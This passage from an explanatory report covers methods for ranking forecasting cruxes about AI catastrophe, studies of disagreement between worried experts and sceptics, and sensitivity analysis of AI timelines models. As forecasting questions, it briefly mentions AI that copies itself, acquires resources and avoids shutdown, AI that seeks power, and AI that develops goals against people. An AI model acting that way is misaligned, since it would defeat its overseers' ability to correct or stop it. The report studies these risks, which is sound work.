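The last measure, *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, compares the new forecast with the old one. If *p*′ is the forecast after the answer, then

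KL = *p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

This is how much better the new forecast is expected to score than the old one, assuming the new one is right and more surprising outcomes earn lower scores. For the coup, it is 2.54 bits if the answer is yes and 0.0005 bits if it is no. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.026 bits, which equals the VOI. If the forecasts are consistent, the two methods always give the same average, so they rank questions in the same order.

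However, KL divergence and the fall in entropy can differ sharply for a single answer. A forecaster who moves from 10% to 90% has reversed her opinion, but her entropy is unchanged because she is exactly as far from certainty as before. If the answer to crux A is yes, her forecast moves from 10% to 30% and her entropy nearly doubles, because 30% is less certain. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues treat the two measures as the same after a yes, but they are equal only when averaged over both answers. The difference matters to researchers who see only the answer that came about. Dai and colleagues were in that position and mainly used KL divergence, partly because it is never negative.

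### Would the answer bring two people together?

The Forecasting Research Institute uses *value of discrimination* (VOD) to find questions that would settle a disagreement. VOD is how much the answer to a question is expected to shrink the disagreement between two people. A question can be informative to both of them and still leave them disagreeing as much as before.

It measures the disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* by adding the KL divergences in both directions. This is what the first person would gain by adopting the second person's forecast if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's if the first is right. Call that total *D*(*a*, *b*). Then

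VOD = *D*(*a*, *b*) − *r* *D*(*a*₁, *b*₁) − (1 − *r*) *D*(*a*₀, *b*₀)

where the subscripts 1 and 0 again mark the forecasts after a yes and after a no. The two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, so *r* is a compromise. To get it, the researchers turn both probabilities into odds, multiply them and take the square root. A positive VOD marks a *convergent* crux, whose answer should narrow the gap, and a negative VOD marks a *divergent* one. Dividing by *D*(*a*, *b*) gives the percentage of the maximum.

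In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area. She puts the chance of AI doom at 60% with or without AGI. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance. He puts the chance of doom at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without it, which makes 1% overall. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the compromise is a 50% chance of AGI.

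With base-10 logarithms, in which a unit is about 3.3 bits, their disagreement starts at 1.28. If AGI arrives it vanishes, and if AGI never arrives it grows to 1.53. So

VOD = 1.28 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1.53 ≈ 0.51

which is 40% of the maximum. The VOI of this question for Alice is zero, since her forecast is 60% either way. It is a good crux for the argument because Bob would move.

The weak point is the compromise probability of 50% for AGI, which neither of them believes. By Bob's own probabilities, the expected disagreement once the answer is known is 0.99 × 1.53, or about 1.52, so he expects the answer to push them further apart. The VOD of 0.51 is what an onlooker who averaged their probabilities would expect. A high VOD also means only that the answer is expected to bring them closer to agreement, not that their forecasts will be more accurate.

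### Small probabilities and quick guesses

The formulas are exact, but their inputs are often guesses. If our forecaster raised the chance of a coup from 1% to 2.5%, the coup's VOI would rise to 0.067 bits and overtake crux A's, yet few people can tell those two probabilities apart for something that has never happened.

This problem affected the top-ranked question for 2030 among the superforecasters surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues. The question was whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like voting, housing or their own bank accounts. One person, who put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, gave this a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk to 10%. Those answers score 25% of the maximum, which lifted the average score of the eight superforecasters from about 0.5% to 3.55%. If that person had put the chance at 0.1% instead of 0.5%, their score would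 have been below 5%.

The same person had spent about a minute on the same question two months earlier and scored 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick scores and their later, slower ones was close to zero, although their scores for questions with later dates were much steadier. One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, who changed the number of zeros after the decimal point, admitted to doing so "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

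Researchers can limit the influence of outliers through how they combine people's scores. Rosenberg and colleagues rank questions by the median, so one unusual answer has little effect. McCaslin and colleagues use the mean, arguing that an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction. With eight people, it makes sense to report both, and to treat a question that ranks high only on the mean as one person's crux.

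A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One forecaster may say 10% after years of study and another because it sounds about right, and the formula gives both the same VOI. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, instead combines experts' views into a "belief" and a "plausibility", which are roughly lower and upper limits on the probability. A forecaster can do something similar by calculating VOI at both ends of the range she finds credible and checking whether the ranking of cruxes changes.

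### Several cruxes at once

VOIs don't simply add up. Eight cruxes as good as crux A would together score 109% of the maximum, which is impossible.

How much a second crux adds depends on how it is related to the first. Suppose two groups of testers examine the same AI system and are bound to reach the same verdict. One verdict provides 0.064 bits of information, and the second adds nothing. If the two cruxes were instead separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as crux A and related only through the catastrophe, together they would provide 0.119 bits. That is slightly less than twice 0.064 because the first answer leaves less uncertainty for the second to remove.

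Two questions can be informative together even if neither is informative alone. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and the ultimate question is whether the coins match, knowing one result doesn't help, but knowing both answers the question. A ranking that scores each question separately would put the questions about both coins at the bottom.

Likelihood ratios are more convenient here. Two independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 3.9 will together multiply them by about 15, taking the forecaster from 10% to 62%. The logarithms of these ratios add, which is why McKeigue, in *Quantifying performance of a diagnostic test*, recommends a measure built on them for medical tests. But AI cruxes are rarely independent. Chip spending, the abilities of AI systems and the number of accidents all tend to rise together.

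The thorough solution is to ask about combinations of answers. McCaslin and colleagues did this with four of their top questions, asking for the probability of each of the 16 possible sets of answers and the risk of extinction given each set. Ten questions would have produced 1,024 sets. A quicker approach is to pick the best crux first, imagine knowing its answer, and then ask which of the others would still be informative.

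### Causes, wording and deadlines

VOI doesn't show whether a crux is a cause or a symptom of the catastrophe, because the formula is symmetrical. Learning whether the catastrophe happens would reduce uncertainty about the crux by exactly as many bits as resolving the crux would reduce uncertainty about the catastrophe.

An answer can also be informative for a reason the question's writer didn't intend. One question in the survey by McCaslin and colleagues was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both very capable and apparently aligned. A yes sounds like bad news, and on average the worried experts raised their forecasts of extinction in response, while the superforecasters lowered theirs. The superforecasters perhaps took a yes to mean that nobody had built very capable AI at all.

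Small changes in wording affect both the chance of a yes and what a yes would mean. Some sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought testers might declare an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown after an unimpressive demonstration. One said he would give a far lower probability if the question required a system to do it unprompted in the real world. Suppose our forecaster gave that stricter version of crux A a 5% chance and would raise their forecast to 60% after a yes. Its VOI would be 0.060 bits, almost the same as before, because the stronger evidence makes up for the lower chance of getting it. An even stricter version would start to resemble the coup question. McCaslin and colleagues adjusted their questions' thresholds partly to avoid such extreme probabilities.

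A crux can also score highly just by nearly repeating the ultimate question. "Will AI cause a catastrophe that makes the front pages?" would score close to 100% for this reason. *The promise of conditional forecasting* therefore excludes cruxes whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question.

The deadline of the ultimate question affects which cruxes look important. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic gave a group of very bad AI outcomes a 7.6% chance before 2100 and a 20% chance between 2200 and 3023. For that sceptic, whether AI progress is about to stall could be a strong crux for this century but a weak one for the next thousand years.

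The crux also needs a deadline, and if the answer is no by 2030, it may still become yes later. Extending the deadline to 2090 would make the answer more conclusive and probably raise the VOI. But the formula doesn't account for when an answer arrives, and by 2090 there might be little time left to use it.

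## Which cruxes do experts name, and do they explain the disagreement about AI?

Experts on AI can name many cruxes, but those that should be resolved by 2030 explain very little of their disagreement about catastrophe. Most of the evidence comes from two small studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which devised the percentage-of-maximum score. In one, researchers interviewed experts to find informative questions. In the other, forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were sceptical of the danger spent eight weeks looking for questions that would settle their argument.

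### Interviewing experts for warning signs

McCaslin and colleagues ran the interview study between May 2022 and October 2023, using a method they call "conditional trees". Each of the 24 interviews took about an hour. The participant first gave a probability of extinction, then named an event that might happen by, say, 2030 and would raise that probability. The participant then named a stronger warning sign for 2050 and another for 2070, giving a new probability of extinction with each. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

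The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Rating them all carefully would have taken each person about 25 hours, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick ratings to help decide which questions to keep, then asked the same eight people to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. This gave them careful ratings for 13 of their own questions and 10 of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

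These are the top five interview questions and the top two from the sites:

| Question | Source | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems cause over a million deaths that no human intended, and experts think the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of things like voting, housing or their bank accounts | Interviews | 3.55% |
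| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think a pathogen that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | Interviews | 1.37% |
| "Superalignment", the effort to align AI far more capable than people, succeeds | Forecasting site | 0.28% |
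| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test that Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor have a bet on | Forecasting site | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every question from the sites. Interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the sites' questions due by then (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 40). Those due later were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

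The comparison somewhat overstates the interviews' advantage. Most of the 13 questions had already been selected for informativeness, whereas the others were chosen for their popularity, and forecasting sites don't set out to collect informative questions. Also, without the single extreme rating behind most of the 3.55%, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%, and the ratio from nine to about six, which would still be a big improvement for an hour's conversation.

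### What a low score means

Even the best scores look tiny. A sceptic might put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, the average among the eight superforecasters. If she gave a question even odds, and the answer would move her estimate to 0.3% or 0.2%, the question would score about 0.29%, roughly the same as the best question from the forecasting sites. For an even-odds question to score 6.3%, the answer would have to move her estimate to 0.465% or 0.035%.

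So an answer that would either nearly double her estimate of the risk or reduce it to almost zero still gives her only 6.3% of what she would gain from knowing the outcome itself. A question with a low score can still matter, but the forecaster expects to be almost as uncertain about extinction after hearing the answer as before.

### Whose cruxes were they?

The nine-to-one result applies only to sceptical superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 worried experts, but only four to six of them rated each question. The experts' top question, at 14.7%, was whether by 2070 there would still be no AI system that was both very capable and apparently aligned. The second, at 10.2%, was about a future with heavy spending on AI, little political attention to safety and agreement among experts that alignment is very hard. A Metaculus question about whether machines will match human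 intelligence by 2040 was third, at 4.2%, ahead of nine of the 11 interview questions the experts rated.

The filter may also have removed questions that the experts would have liked. At that stage, five of the researchers' colleagues guessed what the experts would find informative. As a check, the researchers kept one random question from the bottom half of the ranking, about whether AI systems will buy more than $1 million of goods a year on their own. The experts ranked it second out of seven for 2030.

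Recruitment was also skewed. The researchers found experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. Only one put it below 1%, so the interviews contain few ideas from experts who think the danger is remote. Almost everyone who rated the questions was either a worried expert or a sceptical superforecaster. If the two groups prefer different questions, there is no way to tell whether that comes from their views on AI or from their training.

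One part of the study hints at how far apart the groups are. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four top questions. By then their average forecast had risen to 0.94%, because two of them had raised theirs about fourfold. If all four warnings came true, including the million deaths, their forecast would rise by a factor of 10.7, to about 10%. The worried experts already averaged 17% before any of these events had happened.

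### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 worried and 11 sceptical participants because they disagreed about AI. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. This study is not independent of the conditional-trees survey. All eight superforecasters from that survey took part in this study too, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that the worried groups also overlapped substantially.

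The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. This produced about 250 ideas. The researchers asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these ideas, and about an hour on each of four.

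The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI after GPT-4's release.

The table shows some of the cruxes that mattered most to one side or the other. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not be consistent with one another.

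| What happens by 2030 | Worried group: chance, then risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance, then risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20%, then 6% | 3%, then 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5%, then 2% | 5%, then 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, then 40% | 2%, then 0.20% |
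| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, then 25% | 1%, then 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, then 28% | 5%, then 1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 40%, then 25% | 20%, then 0.75% |

Participants would listen mainly to people on their own side, and most sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. For the median participant on either side, it made no difference to the forecast whether the American economy grows by 4% a year or whether the government requires companies to test AI before release.

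### How much of the gap did the best crux explain?

The METR question did most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect for all 121 pairings of a worried participant with a sceptic. In the middle pair, "Yael" put the risk at 22.9% and "Blake" put it at 0.2%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would move Yael to 30.5% and a no would move her to 19.4%. Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. The compromise probability of a yes is 22.2%, so the expected gap afterwards is

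0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The question therefore narrows the gap by about one point, or 5.35% of the disagreement on the institute's measure. It does so only because Yael would worry less if the tests found nothing, and a yes would widen it.

The sceptics' low forecasts make a small effect almost inevitable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise her forecast above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues in its summary of the study that if one question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

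But perhaps the sceptics are simply wrong about which events are likely. Suppose the worried group is right that the METR finding has a 25% chance. Using the group medians, the sceptics' average forecast after the answer would then be

0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1% ≈ 0.33%

That is about three times where they started, and nowhere near 20%.

### Why did they still disagree?

The evidence is mostly against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement, though it would be the most hopeful one because more discussion could resolve it. At the end of the project, each side wrote down the other side's best arguments, and these largely matched what the other side had written for itself.

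A reader pointed out one exception in a comment on the institute's summary. The worried group's list began with the argument that survival requires many things to go right, and nothing like it appeared in the sceptics' version. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Which argument a person starts from can greatly change their forecast. With five independent conditions, each 50% likely to hold, the chance of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five and about 97% if survival does. People who begin with such different *priors*, meaning the probabilities they hold before looking at the evidence, can read the same news for years and still disagree.

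Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a difference in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

One reader of the summary objected that the worried group's way of reasoning counts as a worldview only if the group applies it to other subjects too, and might otherwise be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, because there is no precedent to cite. Nobody has run the same exercise on a different topic to see whether the group reasons the same way there. For now, "worldview" is mainly a name for the disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

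The researchers may also have asked the wrong questions. Most of the danger people have in mind lies after 2030, and nobody in this study forecast the combined effect of several cruxes. The two sides may also have read the same words differently, with sceptics picturing an unimpressive demonstration and worried participants picturing an AI system holding off a government.

Extra thought can even change whether an event raises or lowers a forecast. In a ten-minute exercise, the median worried participant put the risk at 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. A more rigorous version of the question, with about an hour to think, produced a median of 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Such incidents would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting.

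Different expectations about the long run are the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the most powerful systems.

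The groups gave similar chances that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The list included very low human well-being as well as mass death, so the two sides may have had different disasters in mind. They still disagreed about whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, which the worried group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. The worried group thought a very capable system would probably develop goals that people stood in the way of, while the sceptics saw no compelling reason to expect such goals more than others. Only 22 people took part, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so AI experts in general may not divide along the same lines.

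### Three cruxes about timing

People also argue about when AI will match human abilities and what will follow. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace that argument to three cruxes: whether current methods are enough, how fast capabilities will grow once AI reaches human level, and how fast AI will spread through the economy. Language models wrote most of the report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The cruxes come from published arguments, and nobody asked forecasters how much each answer would change their forecasts, so the report is better evidence of what experts argue about than of what would change their minds.

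Those who think current methods are enough to reach general intelligence point out that AI models have improved predictably with more computing power and data over several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason for this to stop at any particular size. The best opposing case is that this improvement may not lead to general intelligence, because today's systems may lack a working model of the world and a grasp of cause and effect. Developers could also run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. In the most pessimistic version of this case, today's systems also can't invent the better designs that would replace them.

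Later events have weakened this last claim. RAND cites a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, which asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and a quarter at 30% or less. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. Such systems can evidently produce new ideas, at least where a computer can check the result. They are less convincing on open-ended research, as METR's November update showed.

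News that AI has solved novel mathematics problems may do little to settle the argument about risk. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI did so by 2030 and at 0.10% if it didn't.

People fall into three camps on the takeoff crux. Some expect gradual change, because AI should speed up research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, which would leave years to notice and respond. Others expect a feedback loop inside an AI company that compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly before outsiders see anything. A third camp expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas, so a decade or more could pass between fully automated research and superintelligence.

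METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is evidence against the view that AI would barely affect the pace of research. It doesn't help distinguish between the other two camps, because both would expect a moderate speed-up at first. Sarma and colleagues add that automating more of the work doesn't guarantee faster results, since companies may need the automation just to maintain their current pace.

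### How fast will AI spread?

In the dispute over *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through the economy, both sides can accept the same forecast of what AI will be able to do. Those who expect fast diffusion note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Their better argument is that people had to redesign factories to make use of electricity, whereas a sufficiently capable future AI could learn how a company works, fix whatever was holding up its own adoption and do the job from the first day. Competitors would then have to adopt it too.

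The case for slow diffusion is that reorganising a hospital around a chatbot is harder than signing up for one. Regulators have to approve new uses, somebody has to accept liability, and managers have to change how people work. Anything physical also needs robots and factories. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, and workers and voters may resist AI more than they resisted electric motors.

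Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a recent version of this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities, so an impressive new model is no evidence against their position.

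The studies that Sarma and colleagues cite have mixed results, and most are dated. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks that suited it, but substantially worse work on tasks that didn't. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers in Denmark found that AI had almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Supporters of slow diffusion can cite all of these results, but their opponents can reply that even the most important technologies show little effect at first, because companies have to reorganise before they benefit. Because both sides predict similar effects in the early years, this crux may not be resolved until AI is far more capable.

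The obstacles to adoption also vary between organizations. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system, while an AI company can start using its own model the same day. AI could therefore transform AI research long before it transforms the economy, and RAND notes that some people find this especially worrying because outsiders would see so little of the change. The speed of diffusion is a strong crux for forecasts about jobs or economic growth, but it matters much less for forecasts of a catastrophe that begins inside an AI company.

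Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues disagreed about whether fast diffusion of AI should raise or lower a forecast of catastrophe. They considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which would require AI to spread very widely. The worried group's median probability was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. If such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their forecast of catastrophe, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight would lower theirs, some because it would suggest that people could control such systems, and four would keep theirs the same. On the institute's measure, learning the answer would be expected to widen the disagreement by about 5%.

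None of RAND's three cruxes is about what goals advanced AI systems will have, although the worried group's most informative questions for 2030 were mostly about alignment. Someone could expect current methods to work, takeoff to be fast and AI to be everywhere within a few years, and still put the risk of catastrophe near zero because they think alignment is easy.

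## Which assumptions change the quantitative forecasts most?

Quantitative forecasts of when AI will automate AI research depend heavily on whether progress gets easier or harder as it goes on, while many other inputs that sound just as important hardly affect them. Forecasters learn this from models that turn assumptions about computing power, researchers and algorithms into a date. They change an assumption and see how far the date moves, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. Someone who names a crux in an interview has to guess how far the answer would move her forecast. The assumptions that move the date most are the model's cruxes, and they are cruxes about the world only if the model is roughly right.

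### Ten doublings

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate research once its time horizon has doubled ten times, from two hours to about a working year. The first doubling takes six months. If each of the other nine also takes six months, the total is 60 months.

But each doubling might take less time than the last, because better AI helps with the research, or more time, because the easy improvements come first. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

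*d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.9 the ten doublings take about 39 months, and with *r* = 1.1 they take about 96. With *r* = 0.9, the total never exceeds 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months however many doublings there are, and 60 months is how long ten doublings take at constant speed.

The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one input and holds the others at their middle values:

| Input | Range | Total time |
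|---|---|---|
| Length of the first doubling | 4 to 8 months | 40 to 80 months |
| Number of doublings needed | 8 to 12 | 48 to 72 months |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last (*r*) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 39 to 96 months |

The last input, *r*, matters most here, but only because the forecaster is so unsure about it. If she were confident that *r* lies between 0.98 and 1.02, the total would range from 55 to 66 months and *r* would matter least.

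Varying one input at a time also hides how inputs combine. Needing 20 doublings instead of ten adds 60 months if every doubling takes the same time. It adds only 14 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 248 if each takes 10% more. So judging how much the number of doublings needed matters requires an estimate of *r*. Modellers therefore also vary all the inputs together, usually by drawing each one at random from its range and running the model thousands of times. In this example the extremes are 23 months and 171.

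*Scenario discovery*, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in 2010, searches such a set of runs for the conditions under which a given plan fails. Suppose a government needs 48 months to set up inspections of AI companies, so its plan fails if the ten doublings finish sooner. If *d* is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 8 months, and *r* anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the plan fails in 27% of runs. A search program then looks for a simple description of those runs, and one candidate is that the doublings are getting shorter and the first took less than six months. A quarter of all runs fit this description. The plan fails in 84% of them (the description's *density*), and they include 78% of all the failures (its *coverage*). Dropping the second condition raises the coverage to 93% but lowers the density to about half.

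The analyst has to choose between such descriptions, and a short one is better because officials have to remember it. The chosen description is a scenario in the sense of a set of conditions, and nobody had to imagine it first. It also gives officials two things to watch.

### titotal's critique of the first model

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Its forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to every doubling taking the same amount of time and another 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, the shrinking case above.

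In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique. The most important objection was to the shrinking doubling times. titotal drew two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that fit METR's past measurements closely. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months then, so a close fit to past data isn't enough to justify either forecast. titotal also complained that the model fixed the starting time horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements have wide error bars, and said that the published description misrepresented parts of the code.

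Eli Lifland read a draft and disagreed about method, but he accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. The team defends the shrinking doubling times on theoretical grounds. An AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, the trend must turn sharply upwards at some point. That is a fair argument for an upturn, but it doesn't establish when the upturn begins, and the forecast depends on that. It could begin when AI can do a week's work or a decade's.

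In December 2025 the team published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, and conceded a good deal more. With middle values for every input, the old model had produced a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one produced it in December 2031. The team traced the five years to four changes:

- A smaller speed-up from AI that automates only part of the research added about two years. The old model had a bug here. It also assumed, without the team having noticed, that software research doesn't get harder as it advances.
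- Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year.
- Counting the computing power that experiments need added about a year.
- New estimates for other inputs, mostly to do with time horizons, added about a year.

The team said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than all the new evidence since the scenario. So the critics were right that the model's structure deserved more attention than its inputs.

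### Three stages and one growth factor

The AI Futures Model has three stages. The first ends with an *automated coder*, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model estimates when this will happen by extending METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon the forecaster thinks such a system needs. It treats the trend as a function of *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

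The second stage automates *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. It ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, these systems improve themselves, and in some runs they become superintelligent.

By then extra coding ability adds little, because the company has only so much computing power for experiments, but AI's research taste can still improve. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which produces better AI, which has better taste. This loop accelerates by itself if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The team estimates this from three inputs: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much efficiency a given amount of research still yields.

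With the team's middle values, the loop doesn't accelerate, because each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the old model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 13 years in the middle case and 19 months at the old model's rate. The full model's results fall between such extremes more often than these figures suggest, because computing power keeps growing whatever happens to taste.

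Some of the model's 33 parameters matter far more than others, according to the team's basic sensitivity analysis, and the model's website has separate sliders for the five most influential. One of these is the growth factor for time horizons, the equivalent of *r*. When Daniel Kokotajlo set it so that every doubling takes the same time, and kept his other inputs unchanged, his forecast for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. A reader who tried the same change on the website got 2042, presumably because the other settings were different. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

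The horizon an automated coder needs is almost as hard to estimate. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, a difference of just over ten doublings.

Measurement errors look small beside this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons changed more. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about seven months if each doubling takes six months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people,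 a possible bias that remains untested.

### A model with eight parameters

Kwa didn't think a forecast should depend so heavily on a quantity as loosely defined as the time horizon, so he built a model without it. It took him about 15 hours and consists of two equations:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / *CS*)^*v*)

- *S* is the efficiency of AI software, and *S*′ is how fast it is rising.
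- *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is computing power.
- *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them.
- α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power add to research.
- β sets how much harder software is to improve as it gets better.
- *v* sets how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation.

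The first equation describes research. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it does 99%, each gets 100 times as many. The second equation is the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. As *S* rises, AI can do more of the tasks, which frees people for the rest and makes *S* rise faster.

β works against this loop. Dividing the first equation by *S* shows that each doubling of *S* requires 2^β times as much research to keep the growth rate steady. Kwa's range for β runs from 0.3 to 1, so the extra research needed is anywhere from 23% to 100%.

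The effect of *v* is just as large. Raising automation from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*), which is between 4.5 and 67 over Kwa's range of *v*. He starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace held, going from 50% automation to 99% would take 2.7 years with the most favourable *v* and 7.5 years with the least favourable.

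In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date of 99% automation depends heavily on β and *v* and very little on the other inputs. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. Setting β to 0.9 delays it to 2034, and it comes after 2036 only if both β and *v* are near the pessimistic end. In most runs, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

Labour's share of the credit for research, α / (α + ζ), barely changes the forecast date, even though people argue constantly about whether AI companies are short of researchers or short of chips. Automation multiplies the labour while companies keep buying chips, so both inputs grow quickly and research speeds up no matter which gets more of the credit.

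Kwa's much simpler model makes deliberately cautious assumptions and still gives a date in the early 2030s, which is encouraging. The model doesn't use AI's time horizon, and its AI never fully automates research. But his inputs are educated guesses, many taken from other timelines models, and he can't test the model on the past because there was so little automation before 2025.

He also concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Those are big exceptions, and the model's sensitivity analysis can't show what a chip shortage or a treaty would do, because the model takes the growth of computing power and staff from a fixed schedule.

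### Why the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, in April, August and November, and all three revisions brought the dates forward.

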